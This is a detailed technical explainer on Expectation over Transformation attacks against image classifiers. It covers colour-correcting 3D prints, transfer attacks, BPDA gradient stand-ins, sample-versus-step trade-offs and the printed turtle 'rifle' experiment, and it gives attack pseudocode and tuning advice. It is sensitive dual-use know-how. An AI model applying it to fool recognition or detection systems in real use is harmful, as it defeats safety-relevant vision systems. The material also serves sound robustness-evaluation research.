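Athalye and colleagues found large colour errors even in the best commercial 3D printing they could buy, and the errors varied from print to print. A print's colour error is the same in every photograph, but the attacker has to finish optimising before knowing what it will be. Athalye and colleagues therefore treated the error as random and optimised for success across many possible prints.

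Alternatively, the attacker can measure how the printer changes colours. They print patches of known colours, photograph them and fit a colour map, a function that predicts how each colour in the file will appear. If the printer reproduces red at 80% of its intended strength, the attacker sets red to 0.75 in the file to get 0.6 and avoids designs that need red above 0.8. Athalye and colleagues report that Sharif and colleagues used a colour map in 2016 for printed eyeglass frames that fooled a face recogniser.

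A map corrects only errors that repeat from print to print. If red comes out at 80% on one print and 95% on the next, a map fitted to the first makes the second too red. The random model covers this variation, but the perturbation then has to work for colours the printer may never produce. Athalye and colleagues expected that they could have used smaller perturbations with a more accurate printer, or with a finer model that included the printer's colour range. An attacker can also combine the map and the random model, using the map to correct the average error and random draws to cover only the remaining variation.

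### Signs that the distribution is too narrow or too wide

If the distribution is too narrow, adversariality is high for views drawn from it but drops for views outside it, where EOT gives no guarantee, as Athalye and colleagues point out. A tester can detect this by varying one parameter past its limit, for example by measuring success at every angle up to 45 degrees for a picture optimised within 22.5 degrees. A sharp fall just past the limit means that the attack depends on staying within the range. If success is high in simulation but low in photographs taken at angles and distances that the distribution covers, the distribution probably leaves out something else, such as glare or the printer's colour error.

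If the distribution is too wide, success during the optimisation stays low even on views drawn from that distribution, or rises only once the perturbation is conspicuous. A perturbation budget that is too small produces the same symptoms, so the attacker can remove one transformation at a time to see which one makes the attack hardest. Three-dimensional objects are harder to attack than flat images, and Athalye and colleagues generally needed larger perturbations for the objects' textures.

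The attacker should also run the unaltered picture through the same transformations. If the model no longer recognises the unaltered picture in the darkest or noisiest versions, a wrong label for the altered picture in those versions is not evidence that the attack worked.

### Fooling a model the attacker cannot inspect

Random transformations are also used in black-box attacks. The attacker optimises the example on a model they have, called the surrogate, and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target model. Iterative attacks tend to exploit details specific to the surrogate, which is harder when the input is randomly transformed at every step.

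In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) randomly transformed the image during an iterative attack. At each step, with probability 0.5, they resized it to a random width between 299 and 329 pixels and padded it with black to 330. Otherwise, they left it unchanged. They also tried rotation and flipping, but resizing with padding produced the adversarial examples that transferred best.

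With Inception v3 as the surrogate and a max-norm limit of 15 out of 255, input diversity raised the success rate on a related network, Inception v4, from 14.8% to 35.5%. For a stronger attack with momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps' direction, it raised the rate from 36.6% to 63.9%. The success rate on the surrogate stayed at 99.9%. Input diversity helped much less against a network trained to resist adversarial examples, raising the momentum attack's success rate only from 8.9% to 14.3%.

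Xie and colleagues say their method differs from EOT because it aims to avoid overfitting to the surrogate and does not average over transformations at each step. The two methods are still close, because a single random draw is a noisy estimate of that average. Xie and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that their examples fool other networks because networks trained on the same photographs have similar decision boundaries. By this explanation, an example that survives small transformations lies in a wider region beyond the boundary, so it is more likely to fool another network.

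The attack in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* averages over shifts of up to ten pixels in each direction. That gives 21 × 21 = 441 pictures, but a shortcut makes it unnecessary to compute a gradient for each. If a small shift barely changes the network's gradient, then

$$\nabla_x\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,L(T_{ij}(x),y)\ \approx\ W*\nabla_x L(x,y)$$

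where $T_{ij}$ shifts the picture by $i$ and $j$ pixels, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of that shift, and $W$ is a small grid of these weights. The operation $*$ is convolution, which replaces each entry of the gradient with a weighted average of the entries around it. The attacker therefore computes one gradient and blurs it, which suppresses fine patterns much as interpolation does. The best version, which also used input diversity, fooled eight defended models 82% of the time on average.

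Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, averaged over a different kind of copy. Their "scale-invariant" method makes five progressively darker copies by dividing the pixel values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, rather than resizing the picture. They call this model augmentation. A network that first darkens its input is, in effect, a slightly different network, so the attacker gets several surrogates from one. This makes sense only if the network still recognises the darker copies. On 1,000 photographs, the loss of four networks stayed nearly constant when pixel values were multiplied by factors between 0.1 and 1.3. The darkest copy has a factor of 0.0625, below anything they tested. Even so, their strongest attack, which also used shifts, input diversity and a form of momentum, had an average success rate of 93.5% against adversarially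 trained models.

Later attacks mix in other images, warp the picture, or cut it into blocks and shuffle them. Liang and Pun (2026), in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, explain why such attacks often fail on models that label every pixel or draw boxes around objects. Moving the contents of a photograph doesn't change its class, but a map of which pixels show road has to move with the road. Otherwise, the gradient pushes the perturbation in the wrong direction.

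Liang and Pun tested this on street scenes, scoring each model by the overlap between its predicted regions and the true ones. The overlap averaged 66.2% across nine models on clean pictures. An attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image reduced it only to 40.0%, while an attack without transformations reduced it to 31.7%. When they moved the labels along with the blocks, the block-shuffling attack reduced the overlap to 10.1%.

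### When random resizing weakens an attack

*The Scissors Effect* shows that input diversity can reduce transfer, depending on how the surrogate was trained. Its version of input diversity shrinks the picture slightly and pads it back to its original size. This raised average success on four other networks from 44.0% to 58.6% when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered average success from 76.0% to 65.7% when the surrogate had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples).

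A follow-up kept the surrogate's architecture and training method fixed and varied only the max-norm budget of the adversarial examples used in training. The target was Swin-B, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches.

| Training budget (of 255) | Success without input diversity | Success with it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 41.2% | 54.2% | +13.0 |
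| 0.5 | 88.4% | 82.9% | −5.5 |
| 1 | 86.0% | 79.1% | −6.9 |
| 2 | 78.4% | 65.9% | −12.5 |
| 4 | 62.2% | 51.3% | −10.9 |
| 8 | 44.4% | 37.8% | −6.6 |

On a second target, the change was close to zero at budgets of 0.5 and 1, and clearly negative only at budgets of 2 or more. The effect was also smaller on CIFAR-10 and nearly absent on CIFAR-100.

A possible reason, which *The Scissors Effect* does not present as established, is that an ordinary network's gradient is noisy, and averaging it over transformed views removes some of the noise. Adversarial training already smooths the gradient, so resizing would shift it while removing little noise. Even if this explanation is wrong, someone who evaluates a defence with an adversarially trained surrogate may underestimate the attack and so overrate the defence, because most recent transfer attacks apply input diversity by default.

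### The Latent Transfer Attack

In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) combined EOT with optimising a compressed version of the picture rather than its pixels. They used the encoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to turn the picture into a much shorter list of numbers called a latent code. They optimised that code and converted it back to pixels with the matching decoder, which tends to turn small changes in the code into smooth, coarse changes in the picture.

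Its output is 256 pixels wide, but classifiers commonly take 224, so the attack has to survive resizing and cropping. Shaar and colleagues averaged the loss over four random transformations at each of 150 steps. Each transformation resized the picture to between 224 and 288 pixels with a randomly chosen interpolation method, then cropped it up to 8 pixels off centre.

The paper compares the attack with seven others on 1,000 pictures and nine networks, including the surrogate. The table lists the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the average squared change to the pixels is smaller.

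| Surrogate | Success, Latent Transfer Attack | Success, best other attack | PSNR, Latent Transfer Attack | PSNR, best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.9% | 83.4% | 22.3 dB | 26.9 dB |
| ResNet-152 | 92.4% | 90.6% | 22.0 dB | 26.6 dB |
| VGG-16 | 98.4% | 79.3% | 18.8 dB | 24.9 dB |

The gains were largest on vision transformers. Adversarial images made using ResNet-50 fooled the transformer ViT-B/16 71.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the best other attack. Against five defences, the attack's average success rate was 70.8%, compared with 47.9%.

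However, the perturbations were larger than those of the strongest competing attacks. The nominal budget was 16 out of 255, but Shaar and colleagues penalised changes beyond it rather than forbidding them. A perturbation within that budget has a PSNR of at least 24.05 dB, and the attack's average was below this for every surrogate. Its mean squared change was roughly three to four times that of the best other attack. The penalty seems to have had little effect, since varying the nominal budget from 4 to 32 left average success between 89.5% and 89.9%. The results therefore do not show how much of the advantage would remain if the perturbations were the same size.

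When Shaar and colleagues removed the random transformations, the average success of examples made on ResNet-50 fell from 89.9% to 81.9%. The full attack also smooths the latent code every ten steps to improve the picture's appearance. Without that smoothing or the budget penalty, the transformations raised success by only 1.3 points, from 96.8% to 98.1%. Shaar and colleagues call EOT the main driver of transfer, but optimising the latent code alone accounted for most of the success. In the full attack, the transformations also made the perturbation larger, lowering PSNR from 23.1 to 22.3 dB, so part of the eight-point gain may come from the larger perturbation.

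## Computing the gradient and running the optimisation

An EOT attacker estimates the average over transformations from a random sample at each step. This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[L(t(x'))\right]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\nabla_{x'}L(t(x'))\right]$$

Here $L(t(x'))$ is the attack loss under one transformation, for example $-\log P(y_{\text{target}}\mid t(x'))$. For a finite set of transformations, the identity holds because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and the probabilities are constant factors. In the four-pixel example, the two gradients were (4, 1, −2, 1) and (1, −2, 1, 4), and their average, (2.5, −0.5, −0.5, 2.5), is the gradient of the average score. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the identity to attack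 classifiers that transform their input at random.

For a continuous range, such as all angles up to 22.5 degrees, an integral replaces the sum. The identity then also requires that the loss doesn't jump as $x'$ changes. Suppose a transformation adds a random number between 0 and 1 to an input value $x$ in the same range, and the attack succeeds if the total exceeds 1. The probability of success is $x$, so its gradient is 1. But for any single draw, a tiny change in $x$ almost never turns failure into success, so every sampled gradient is zero. Adversariality has the same problem, so EOT uses the log-probability instead.

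The estimate uses $K$ random transformations:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_{x'}L(t_k(x'))$$

Its expected value is the true gradient even when $K$ is 1. Larger values of $K$ only reduce the noise.

### The loop

The following procedure makes a targeted example within a max-norm budget `eps`. The function `limit(v, a, b)` raises any value below `a` to `a` and lowers any value above `b` to `b`.

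```
x_adv = x
repeat for N steps:
    g = 0
    repeat K times:
        t = random transformation from T        # sample
        z = t(x_adv)                            # transform
        loss = -log P(target | z)               # score
        g = g + gradient(loss, x_adv) / K       # average the gradients
    x_adv = x_adv - step * sign(g)              # step
    x_adv = x + limit(x_adv - x, -eps, eps)     # project onto the budget
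    x_adv = limit(x_adv, 0, 1)                  # clip to valid pixel values
return x_adv
```

The final clip can't push the perturbation over the budget, because the original pixel values already lie between 0 and 1 and clipping only moves the altered values closer to them. For a Euclidean budget, if the perturbation's norm exceeds $\epsilon$, the projection multiplies the whole perturbation by $\epsilon$ divided by that norm, so a perturbation of norm 5 with a budget of 2 shrinks to 40% of its size.

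Athalye and colleagues used the penalty form of the objective, so they added $\lambda$ times the LAB distance to the loss and needed only the final clip. For 3D objects they tried several values of $\lambda$ and checked each result on 100 transformations that the optimisation had not used. They report keeping the example with the smallest $\lambda$ that reached 90% adversariality. In their formula, however, a smaller $\lambda$ penalises distance less, so an attacker who wants the least visible perturbation should keep the largest $\lambda$ that reaches 90%.

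The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library, includes the averaging step. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a wrapper, `ExpectationOverTransformations`, that replaces a classifier's predictions and gradients with averages over a chosen number of random transformations. The wrapped classifier has the same interface as the original, so the library's existing gradient attacks work on it unchanged.

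### Differentiating through warps and renderings

The gradient in the loop has to pass back through the transformation. For a linear warp $t(x)=Ax+b$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x}L=A^{\top}\nabla_{z}L$$

where $z$ is the transformed picture. Each transformed pixel passes its gradient back to the pixels it came from, in proportion to their weights. In the rotation example, bilinear interpolation gave four source pixels weights of about 45%, 28%, 16% and 10%. If the gradient at the rotated pixel is 2, the source pixels receive 0.90, 0.56, 0.32 and 0.20. Pixels outside a crop receive nothing, and halving the brightness halves the gradient. If the simulated camera cuts off values below black or above white, the gradient is also zero wherever it does so.

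A 3D renderer needs more preparation. Standard renderers calculate which point of the texture appears at each screen pixel, and Athalye and colleagues modified one to return this mapping. They used the mapping to build $M$ and $b$ for a given pose, then differentiated $Mx+b$ instead of the renderer. This works because the pose stays fixed while the gradient is computed, and only the texture's colours change.

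Suppose a texture has three points and the screen has two pixels. In one pose, the first pixel's colour is a mix of 70% point 1 and 30% point 2, the second pixel shows only point 2, and point 3 is on the far side of the object. If the gradients at the two pixels are 1 and −2, point 1 receives 0.7, point 2 receives 0.3 − 2 = −1.7, and point 3 receives 0. Point 3 gets a gradient only from poses that show it, so the attacker has to sample poses that together show the whole object.

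Computing a new $M$ and $b$ for every pose is slow. Athalye and colleagues averaged the loss over batches of 40 poses, reusing up to 80% of the poses from one step to the next, so that each step needed at least 8 new ones. At the maximum rate of reuse, 100 steps need 832 renderings instead of 4,000. The attacker still has to recompute all 40 gradients at each step, because the texture has changed. With reuse, successive batches share most of their poses, so their errors are similar and cancel more slowly over the steps.

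### Rounding and other steps without a useful gradient

Every step of JPEG compression is essentially linear except the rounding of the DCT coefficients. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, since 2.3 still rounds to 2 after a small change, so no gradient reaches the steps before it.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner solve this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker uses the real operation on the forward pass, which computes the model's output, and replaces it with a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. The simplest stand-in is the identity, which treats the rounded value as if it were the original. If raising a pattern's amount above 2.3 would help the attack, the identity gives a gradient that lets the attacker keep raising it. The first small steps don't change the model's input, but once the amount passes 2.5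 it rounds to 3 and the input changes. Because each step is only approximately right, BPDA often needs more steps.

Using the stand-in on the forward pass as well would optimise the example for a different model from the one under attack. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried this on two defences, it failed completely against one and was many times less effective against the other.

A smoother stand-in for rounding is

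$$r(x)=\lfloor x\rceil+(x-\lfloor x\rceil)^3$$

where $\lfloor x\rceil$ is $x$ rounded to the nearest whole number. At 2.3 it gives 2.027 with a slope of 0.27, and its slope rises to 0.75 just below 2.5. The function still jumps there, from 2.125 to 2.875. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, used this function on both passes. This was consistent in their case, because they had put the smooth version into the defended model itself. An attacker facing ordinary JPEG files should keep true rounding on the forward pass.

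A stand-in gradient works less well than the exact gradient when the attacker can compute the exact one. Sitawarin and colleagues tested this with photographs from ten ImageNet classes on BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of transformations to each picture. They ran a 40-step EOT attack with a max-norm budget of 16 out of 255. The table gives accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Without an attack, accuracy was 87% to 88%.

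| Gradient used for the transformations | Differentiable transformations only | All transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 26.1% | – |
| Identity | 41.3% | 36.5% |
| Mostly from networks trained to imitate them | 65.3% | 52.3% |
| Exact where possible, trained networks elsewhere | – | 25.2% |

The trained networks did worse than the identity. One likely reason is that each of their output pixels could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, whereas a random crop can move pixels much further. The identity approximates rounding well because rounding changes each value only slightly, but for a rotation or a crop it assigns the gradient to the wrong pixels.

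Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, also found that the identity gives a weaker attack than the true gradient. Their defence passes each picture through one of several small trained filters, chosen at random, before it reaches the classifier. In two attacks on each of four classifiers, replacing the filters' gradient with the identity left accuracy about one to nine points higher than using the real one.

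### How noisy the gradient estimate is

Suppose one coordinate of the gradient has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 over the transformation distribution. The average of $K$ samples also has a mean of 0.1, but its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{K}$. If the errors are normally distributed, the average has the right sign with probability $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{K})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

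| Samples | 1 | 10 | 40 | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right sign | 54% | 62% | 74% | 84% | 98% |

These odds are not unusually bad. Sitawarin and colleagues ran the standard EOT attack on their own defence and measured the variance of the gradient's signs across random transformations. With signs of +1 or −1, the variance was 0.97, compared with 1 for coin flips. If all pixel values were equally noisy, a single sample would have the more common sign only about 59% of the time.

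An attacker who can compute 400 gradients can use them for one step with 400 samples or for 400 steps with one sample each. In the second case, each step moves the pixel value in the right direction 54% of the time. If the mean gradient stays the same throughout, the value ends up on the right side of its starting point about 94% of the time, slightly less than the 98% for a single step with 400 samples. In practice, the mean gradient changes as the picture changes, and the attacker can follow it by taking many small steps but not by taking one large step.

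A standard result for smooth convex problems, which Sitawarin and colleagues cite, describes the same trade-off. After $T$ steps with gradient noise $\sigma$, the error is of order $1/T+\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. With $K$ samples per step, the noise term becomes $\sigma/\sqrt{KT}$, which depends only on the total number of gradients. The first term shrinks as the number of steps grows, so for a fixed total it is better to take more steps with fewer samples each. Neural networks are not convex, so this is only a guide. Fewer steps with more samples can also run faster, because a graphics processor can compute the samples within a step in parallel but has to take the steps one after another.

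### Many steps or many samples

Sitawarin and colleagues varied both numbers in attacks on their defence, which averages its predictions over 20 random transformations. They compared the usual EOT objective, which averages the losses, with one that averages the model's raw class scores and then computes a single loss. The table shows the defence's accuracy under attack, compared with 89% without an attack. Where a cell has two figures, they come from separate runs.

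| Steps | Samples per step | Gradients per picture | Average of the losses | Loss of the average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 82.3% | 80.7% |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 74.8% | 70.7% |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 73.4%, 74.5% | 66.1%, 66.6% |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 76.1% | 62.5% |
| 800 | 10 | 8,000 | 71.7% | 58.3% |

With the second objective, going from 50 to 200 steps lowered accuracy by about 15 points, or about seven for each doubling of the steps. Beyond 200 steps, doubling either the steps or the samples lowered accuracy by about four more points. With the usual objective, extra samples did not lower accuracy further, so noise was not the only limit on that attack.

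Some attacks work with a single sample per step. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that ordinary projected gradient descent, without averaging, does well against most of the random defences they examined if it takes more and smaller steps. Momentum also helps, because it averages the current gradient with those of earlier steps. One of Sitawarin and colleagues' improved attacks on their randomised defence left the model with 51% accuracy without momentum and 6% with a combination of several momentum terms.

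*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends averaging a noisy gradient over several queries rather than averaging the results of several separate failed attacks, because an iterative attack succeeds only if its gradient is stable.

Published advice on how many samples to use varies. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reports no significant gain above 10 samples per step on the random defences it tested. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), increasing the number of samples from one to five made a transfer attack substantially stronger, while using 10 added little and greatly increased the running time.

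Guesmi and Shafique found no such plateau. They attacked their defence on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 with 5, 10 and 20 samples per step, keeping the other settings fixed. The table shows the accuracy that remained after each attack.

| Max-norm budget (of 255) | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples | Drop from 5 to 20, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% | 5.8 |
| 2 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% | 13.8 |
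| 4 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% | 19.1 |
| 8 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% | 19.0 |

At a budget of 8, accuracy fell by another six points between 10 and 20 samples, so 20 was probably still too few. *DRIFT* reports 56.7% for this model at a budget of 4 in its main results. That is close to the five-sample figure here and 18 points above the 20-sample figure, so the main results overstate the defence's robustness.

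Guesmi and Shafique's defence is a hard case for sampling because they trained its filters to have gradients that point in different directions. But it has only four filters, so if the choice of filter is the only source of randomness, an attacker can compute the average gradient exactly by running all four. This takes less computation than five random draws, which miss any given filter 24% of the time.

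The value of an extra transformed view also depends on how much it differs from the others. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) argues that complementary views can steady the average gradient, while redundant views add little and badly distorted ones can weaken it. It compares transformation attacks at the same number of views per step, so that an attack doesn't appear better only because it uses more views.

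### Signs that the optimisation is failing

The loss at each step is a poor guide to progress, because each step uses different transformations and some are harder than others. Measuring the loss and the success rate on the same few hundred held-out transformations every 50 steps or so is a better guide.

If the training loss falls but success on held-out transformations stays low, the attacker should also measure success on the transformations used in the optimisation. High success on those means the example has overfitted to them, which can happen if the attacker draws one small set at the start and never replaces it. If success is low on both, the loss may be falling without changing any labels, as in the earlier example where the target class reached a probability of 0.4 in every view but was never the most likely class. Another possible cause is a stand-in on the forward pass, because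 the loss is then computed on the wrong model.

A held-out loss that keeps fluctuating usually means the steps are too large or the gradient is too noisy. A sign step moves every pixel value by the full step size even when its gradient is close to zero, so near a good solution many values move back and forth at random. Shrinking the step size over time, adding samples or using momentum should reduce this. Slow progress can be normal. Sitawarin and colleagues needed over 1,000 steps before their best attack levelled off, while about 10 are enough for ordinary models without randomness.

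Success may also be high only near the centre of the distribution, for example at angles close to zero. The budget may be too small for the full range, or the attacker may be sampling the edges too rarely. With angles drawn uniformly up to 22.5 degrees either way, only 11% of draws lie beyond 20 degrees, so 55% of steps with five samples include no angle that large. Dividing the range into five equal parts and drawing one angle from each covers it more evenly without changing the average. Using the identity as a stand-in for a rotation produces the same pattern, because the approximation is nearly correct for small angles and wrong for large ones.

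Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list several other symptoms of a faulty gradient, including a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, random search that finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none, and a success rate that stays below 100% even when the perturbation size is unlimited. With EOT, even a genuine picture of the target class can be misclassified under the harshest transformations, so the genuine picture's success rate is a fairer standard than 100% for the last test.

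The attacker can also check the gradient by moving the input slightly in some direction and comparing the change in loss with the change the gradient predicts. Both measurements must use the same random transformations. Guesmi and Shafique did this along random directions and found a median mismatch of 0.005 to 0.008, which they took as evidence that their gradients were informative. But their gradients had a median length of 1.67, and an image of the usual input size has 150,528 values, so the predicted slope along a random direction is typically only about $1.67/\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx0.004$. The mismatch was therefore as large as the slope they were checking. Along the gradient itself, the predicted slope would be 1.67, and an error of 0.005 would be negligible.

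## The original experiments on images and 3D-printed objects

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on flat images, on simulated 3D objects, and on two objects that they 3D-printed and photographed. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen class, which is harder than targeting one that already resembles the object. The classifier was always Inception v3, a network from 2015 that labels 78.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly.

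### Flat images

They took the first 1,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set and made one adversarial example from each, using the same distance penalty $\lambda$ throughout. They then tested every example under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, zoom, translation, brightness change and noise. The table shows the results next to those for the simulated objects. The standard deviations (SD) measure how much the rates varied between examples.

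| Input | Correct class, mean | SD | Target class, mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat images, original | 70.0% | 36.4 | 0.01% | 0.3 |
| Flat images, adversarial | 0.9% | 2.0 | 96.4% | 4.4 |
| Simulated objects, original | 68.8% | 31.2 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Simulated objects, adversarial | 1.1% | 3.1 | 83.4% | 21.7 |

The adversarial images had a mean adversariality of 96.4%, and few scored much lower. Inception v3 gave the correct label 0.9% of the time and some other wrong label the remaining 2.7%.

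The network recognised the original photographs only 70.0% of the time under the same transformations. It gets about 22% of ImageNet photographs wrong even without them, so if the first 1,000 photographs are typical, the transformations account for about eight points of the 30-point shortfall. A zoom of 1.4 can push part of an object out of the frame, and the strongest noise has a standard deviation of about 25 levels out of 255.

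The errors were also concentrated in certain photographs. The standard deviation was 36.4 points. It would have been close to zero if all the photographs had been equally difficult, and 46 points if Inception v3 had recognised each one either always or never. This suggests that the network got many photographs right, or wrong, under nearly all transformations.

The attack therefore lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 69 percentage points, not 99. The adversariality figure needs no such correction, because the classifier gave the originals the target label only 0.01% of the time.

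### Simulated objects

For the second experiment, Athalye and colleagues downloaded ten 3D models: a barrel, a baseball, a dog, an orange, a turtle, a clownfish, a sofa, a teddy bear, a car and a taxi. They chose 20 random target classes for each model, optimised a texture for each pair of model and target, and tested each of the 200 textures in 100 random poses.

Mean adversariality was 83.4%, 13 points lower than for the flat images, even though the perturbations were far larger. The average distance per pixel in LAB colour space was about 100 times greater ($5.9\times10^{-3}$ compared with $5.6\times10^{-5}$).

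Some textures must have scored far below the mean of 83.4%, because the standard deviation was 21.7 points and no texture can score more than 16.6 points above the mean. For example, 170 textures at 92.5% and 30 at 32% would give almost exactly these figures. Most of the textures worked very well, then, but an attacker who picked one object and one target could not count on a result near 83%.

Athalye and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda$ for each pair, aiming for 90% adversariality on held-out transformations. If every pair had reached that target, the final mean would have been around 90% or higher. Some pairs must therefore have missed it at all four values, and they evidently stayed in the results. A weaker penalty might have brought some of them up to the target, but it would have made the pattern more visible.

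### The printed turtle and baseball

The third experiment used full-colour 3D prints of a turtle and a baseball. The randomly chosen targets were "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. Athalye and colleagues took 100 photographs of each adversarial object, walking around it and moving it up and down.

| Label from Inception v3 | Turtle | Baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | 82 | 59 |
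| Another wrong class | 16 | 31 |
| Correct class | 2 | 10 |

ImageNet has five classes of turtle, and any of them counted as correct.

They also photographed prints with the original textures, and report that Inception v3 recognised these with 100% accuracy over a large number of samples. The errors on the adversarial prints must therefore come from the texture, rather than the shape of the objects, the printing process or the camera. This comparison is cleaner than the one in simulation, where the classifier got nearly a third of the views of unaltered objects wrong. The simulation showed the objects from every direction, and some of the ten 3D models may have been hard to recognise from any angle.

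The baseball's lower score of 59% doesn't necessarily mean that printing weakened the attack. It is about 1.1 standard deviations below the simulated mean, so scores this low were not unusual even without printing. Two objects are too few to separate the effect of printing from the difficulty of a particular object and target.

The public claims went further than these counts. The four researchers belonged to a group called labsix, whose *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) described a turtle that the network classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint" and a baseball classified as an espresso at every angle. In the published counts, the network did not assign the target label to 18 photographs of the turtle and 41 of the baseball.

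labsix also showed that the objects could still fool the classifier against backgrounds that suited the original object, such as water behind the turtle or a baseball mitt around the ball. The optimisation had used only solid background colours, so this is some evidence that the textures worked in scenes unlike the simulated ones.

### Wrong labels close to the target

When the classifier did not choose the target class, it usually still chose a wrong one. It mislabelled 16 of the 18 turtle photographs that it did not label as a rifle, and 31 of the 41 baseball photographs that it did not assign to the target class.

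Many of these labels were related to the target. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", in that order. The baseball was often labeled "coffee" or "bakery".

Athalye and colleagues report this pattern but don't test what causes it. A likely cause is that related classes share visual features. A texture that raises the score for "rifle" probably does so partly through features that also raise the score for "revolver". If a photograph hides or darkens the details that distinguish the two, "revolver" can score higher than "rifle" while "turtle" still scores low.

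Whether these cases count as failures depends on the attacker's goal. If a system raises an alarm at any firearm, a turtle labelled "revolver" would trigger it just as one labelled "rifle" would. An attacker who only needed to hide the object's identity would have succeeded in 98 photographs of the turtle and 90 of the baseball.

### Printing errors and visible patterns

Athalye and colleagues varied the colours at random during the optimisation, so a print with the wrong colours looked much like one of the versions on which the texture had been optimised. Varying the colours favours patterns that depend on contrast over patterns that depend on an exact colour. If two neighbouring patches have red values of 0.3 and 0.6, adding 0.15 to both leaves the difference at 0.3, and multiplying both by 0.7 reduces it only to 0.21. Camera noise and changes of lighting can still hide a faint contrast,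 so the optimisation also favours strong contrasts, which are easier to see.

In one experiment, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) tested whether people could guess which labels a classifier had given to 106 of the simulated objects from Athalye and colleagues. Each participant saw three views of an object and chose between two labels, the classifier's and one taken from another object in the set. Five photographs illustrated each label. Of the 368 people in the analysis, 83% picked the classifier's label more often than chance. As a group, people picked it more often than chance for 78% of the objects.

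The textures therefore contain something that people can connect with the target, such as marks on an orange that look a little like a power drill. But the test made this easy to notice, because people chose between only two labels and the test included only objects that the classifier had assigned to the target with over 95% confidence from at least three views. Zhou and Firestone think people would be unlikely to name the target without being given options. A person would still call the object an orange, so it remains an adversarial example, although the alteration is visible.

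Zhou and Firestone conjecture that visible noise will tend to resemble the target class whenever the attack is robust and transferable and the classifier is about as accurate as a person. This fits the earlier argument that a perturbation can survive many viewpoints only by using features that the classifier responds to from every viewpoint.

### Other objects and newer classifiers

The 2018 experiments don't show how well the attack works on other printed objects or other classifiers. The photographs also give only a rough success rate, because a sample of 100 leaves several percentage points of uncertainty and a person chose every viewpoint by hand. Athalye and colleagues do not call the viewpoints random.

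The closest later test uses EOT on 20 printed objects, ten times as many as the original experiments, though it does not repeat the turtle or the baseball. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, made ten objects using ResNet-101 and ten using DenseNet-121, two other ImageNet classifiers. They placed each object on three different backgrounds and circled it with a smartphone for about 20 seconds, which gave 200 frames each time. Counting every frame leaves the photographer less room to choose favourable angles, although neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the bottom of the object never appears.

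When each object was shown to the classifier used to make it, the classifier gave the target label in 76% to 92% of frames, depending on the classifier and the background. The average was about 83%, almost the same as the turtle's result, so the turtle's success is unlikely to have been luck, at least for an attacker with full access to the model.

Huang and colleagues also tested the printed objects on classifiers they had not used in the optimisation. The table gives the share of frames labelled as the target, averaged over the three backgrounds.

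| Classifier tested | Objects made using ResNet-101 | Objects made using DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| The one used to make them | 83.1% | 82.4% |
| Inception v3 | 55.5% | 34.8% |
| VGG-16 | 27.4% | 38.9% |
| Swin-B | 67.9% | 60.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 47.0% | 27.6% |

The two vision transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B/16, are newer designs than Inception v3, but they were not consistently harder to fool than the older networks. The success rate sometimes depended heavily on the background. The objects made using ResNet-101 succeeded against ResNet-50 in 42% of frames on one background and 85% on another.

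These results depended on a change to the method. Huang and colleagues first reconstructed the object from a few photographs as a neural radiance field, a model that computes the colour and density at each point in space. They then optimised the parameters that produce its colours, rather than optimising the object's surface colours directly, and allowed small changes to the object's shape.

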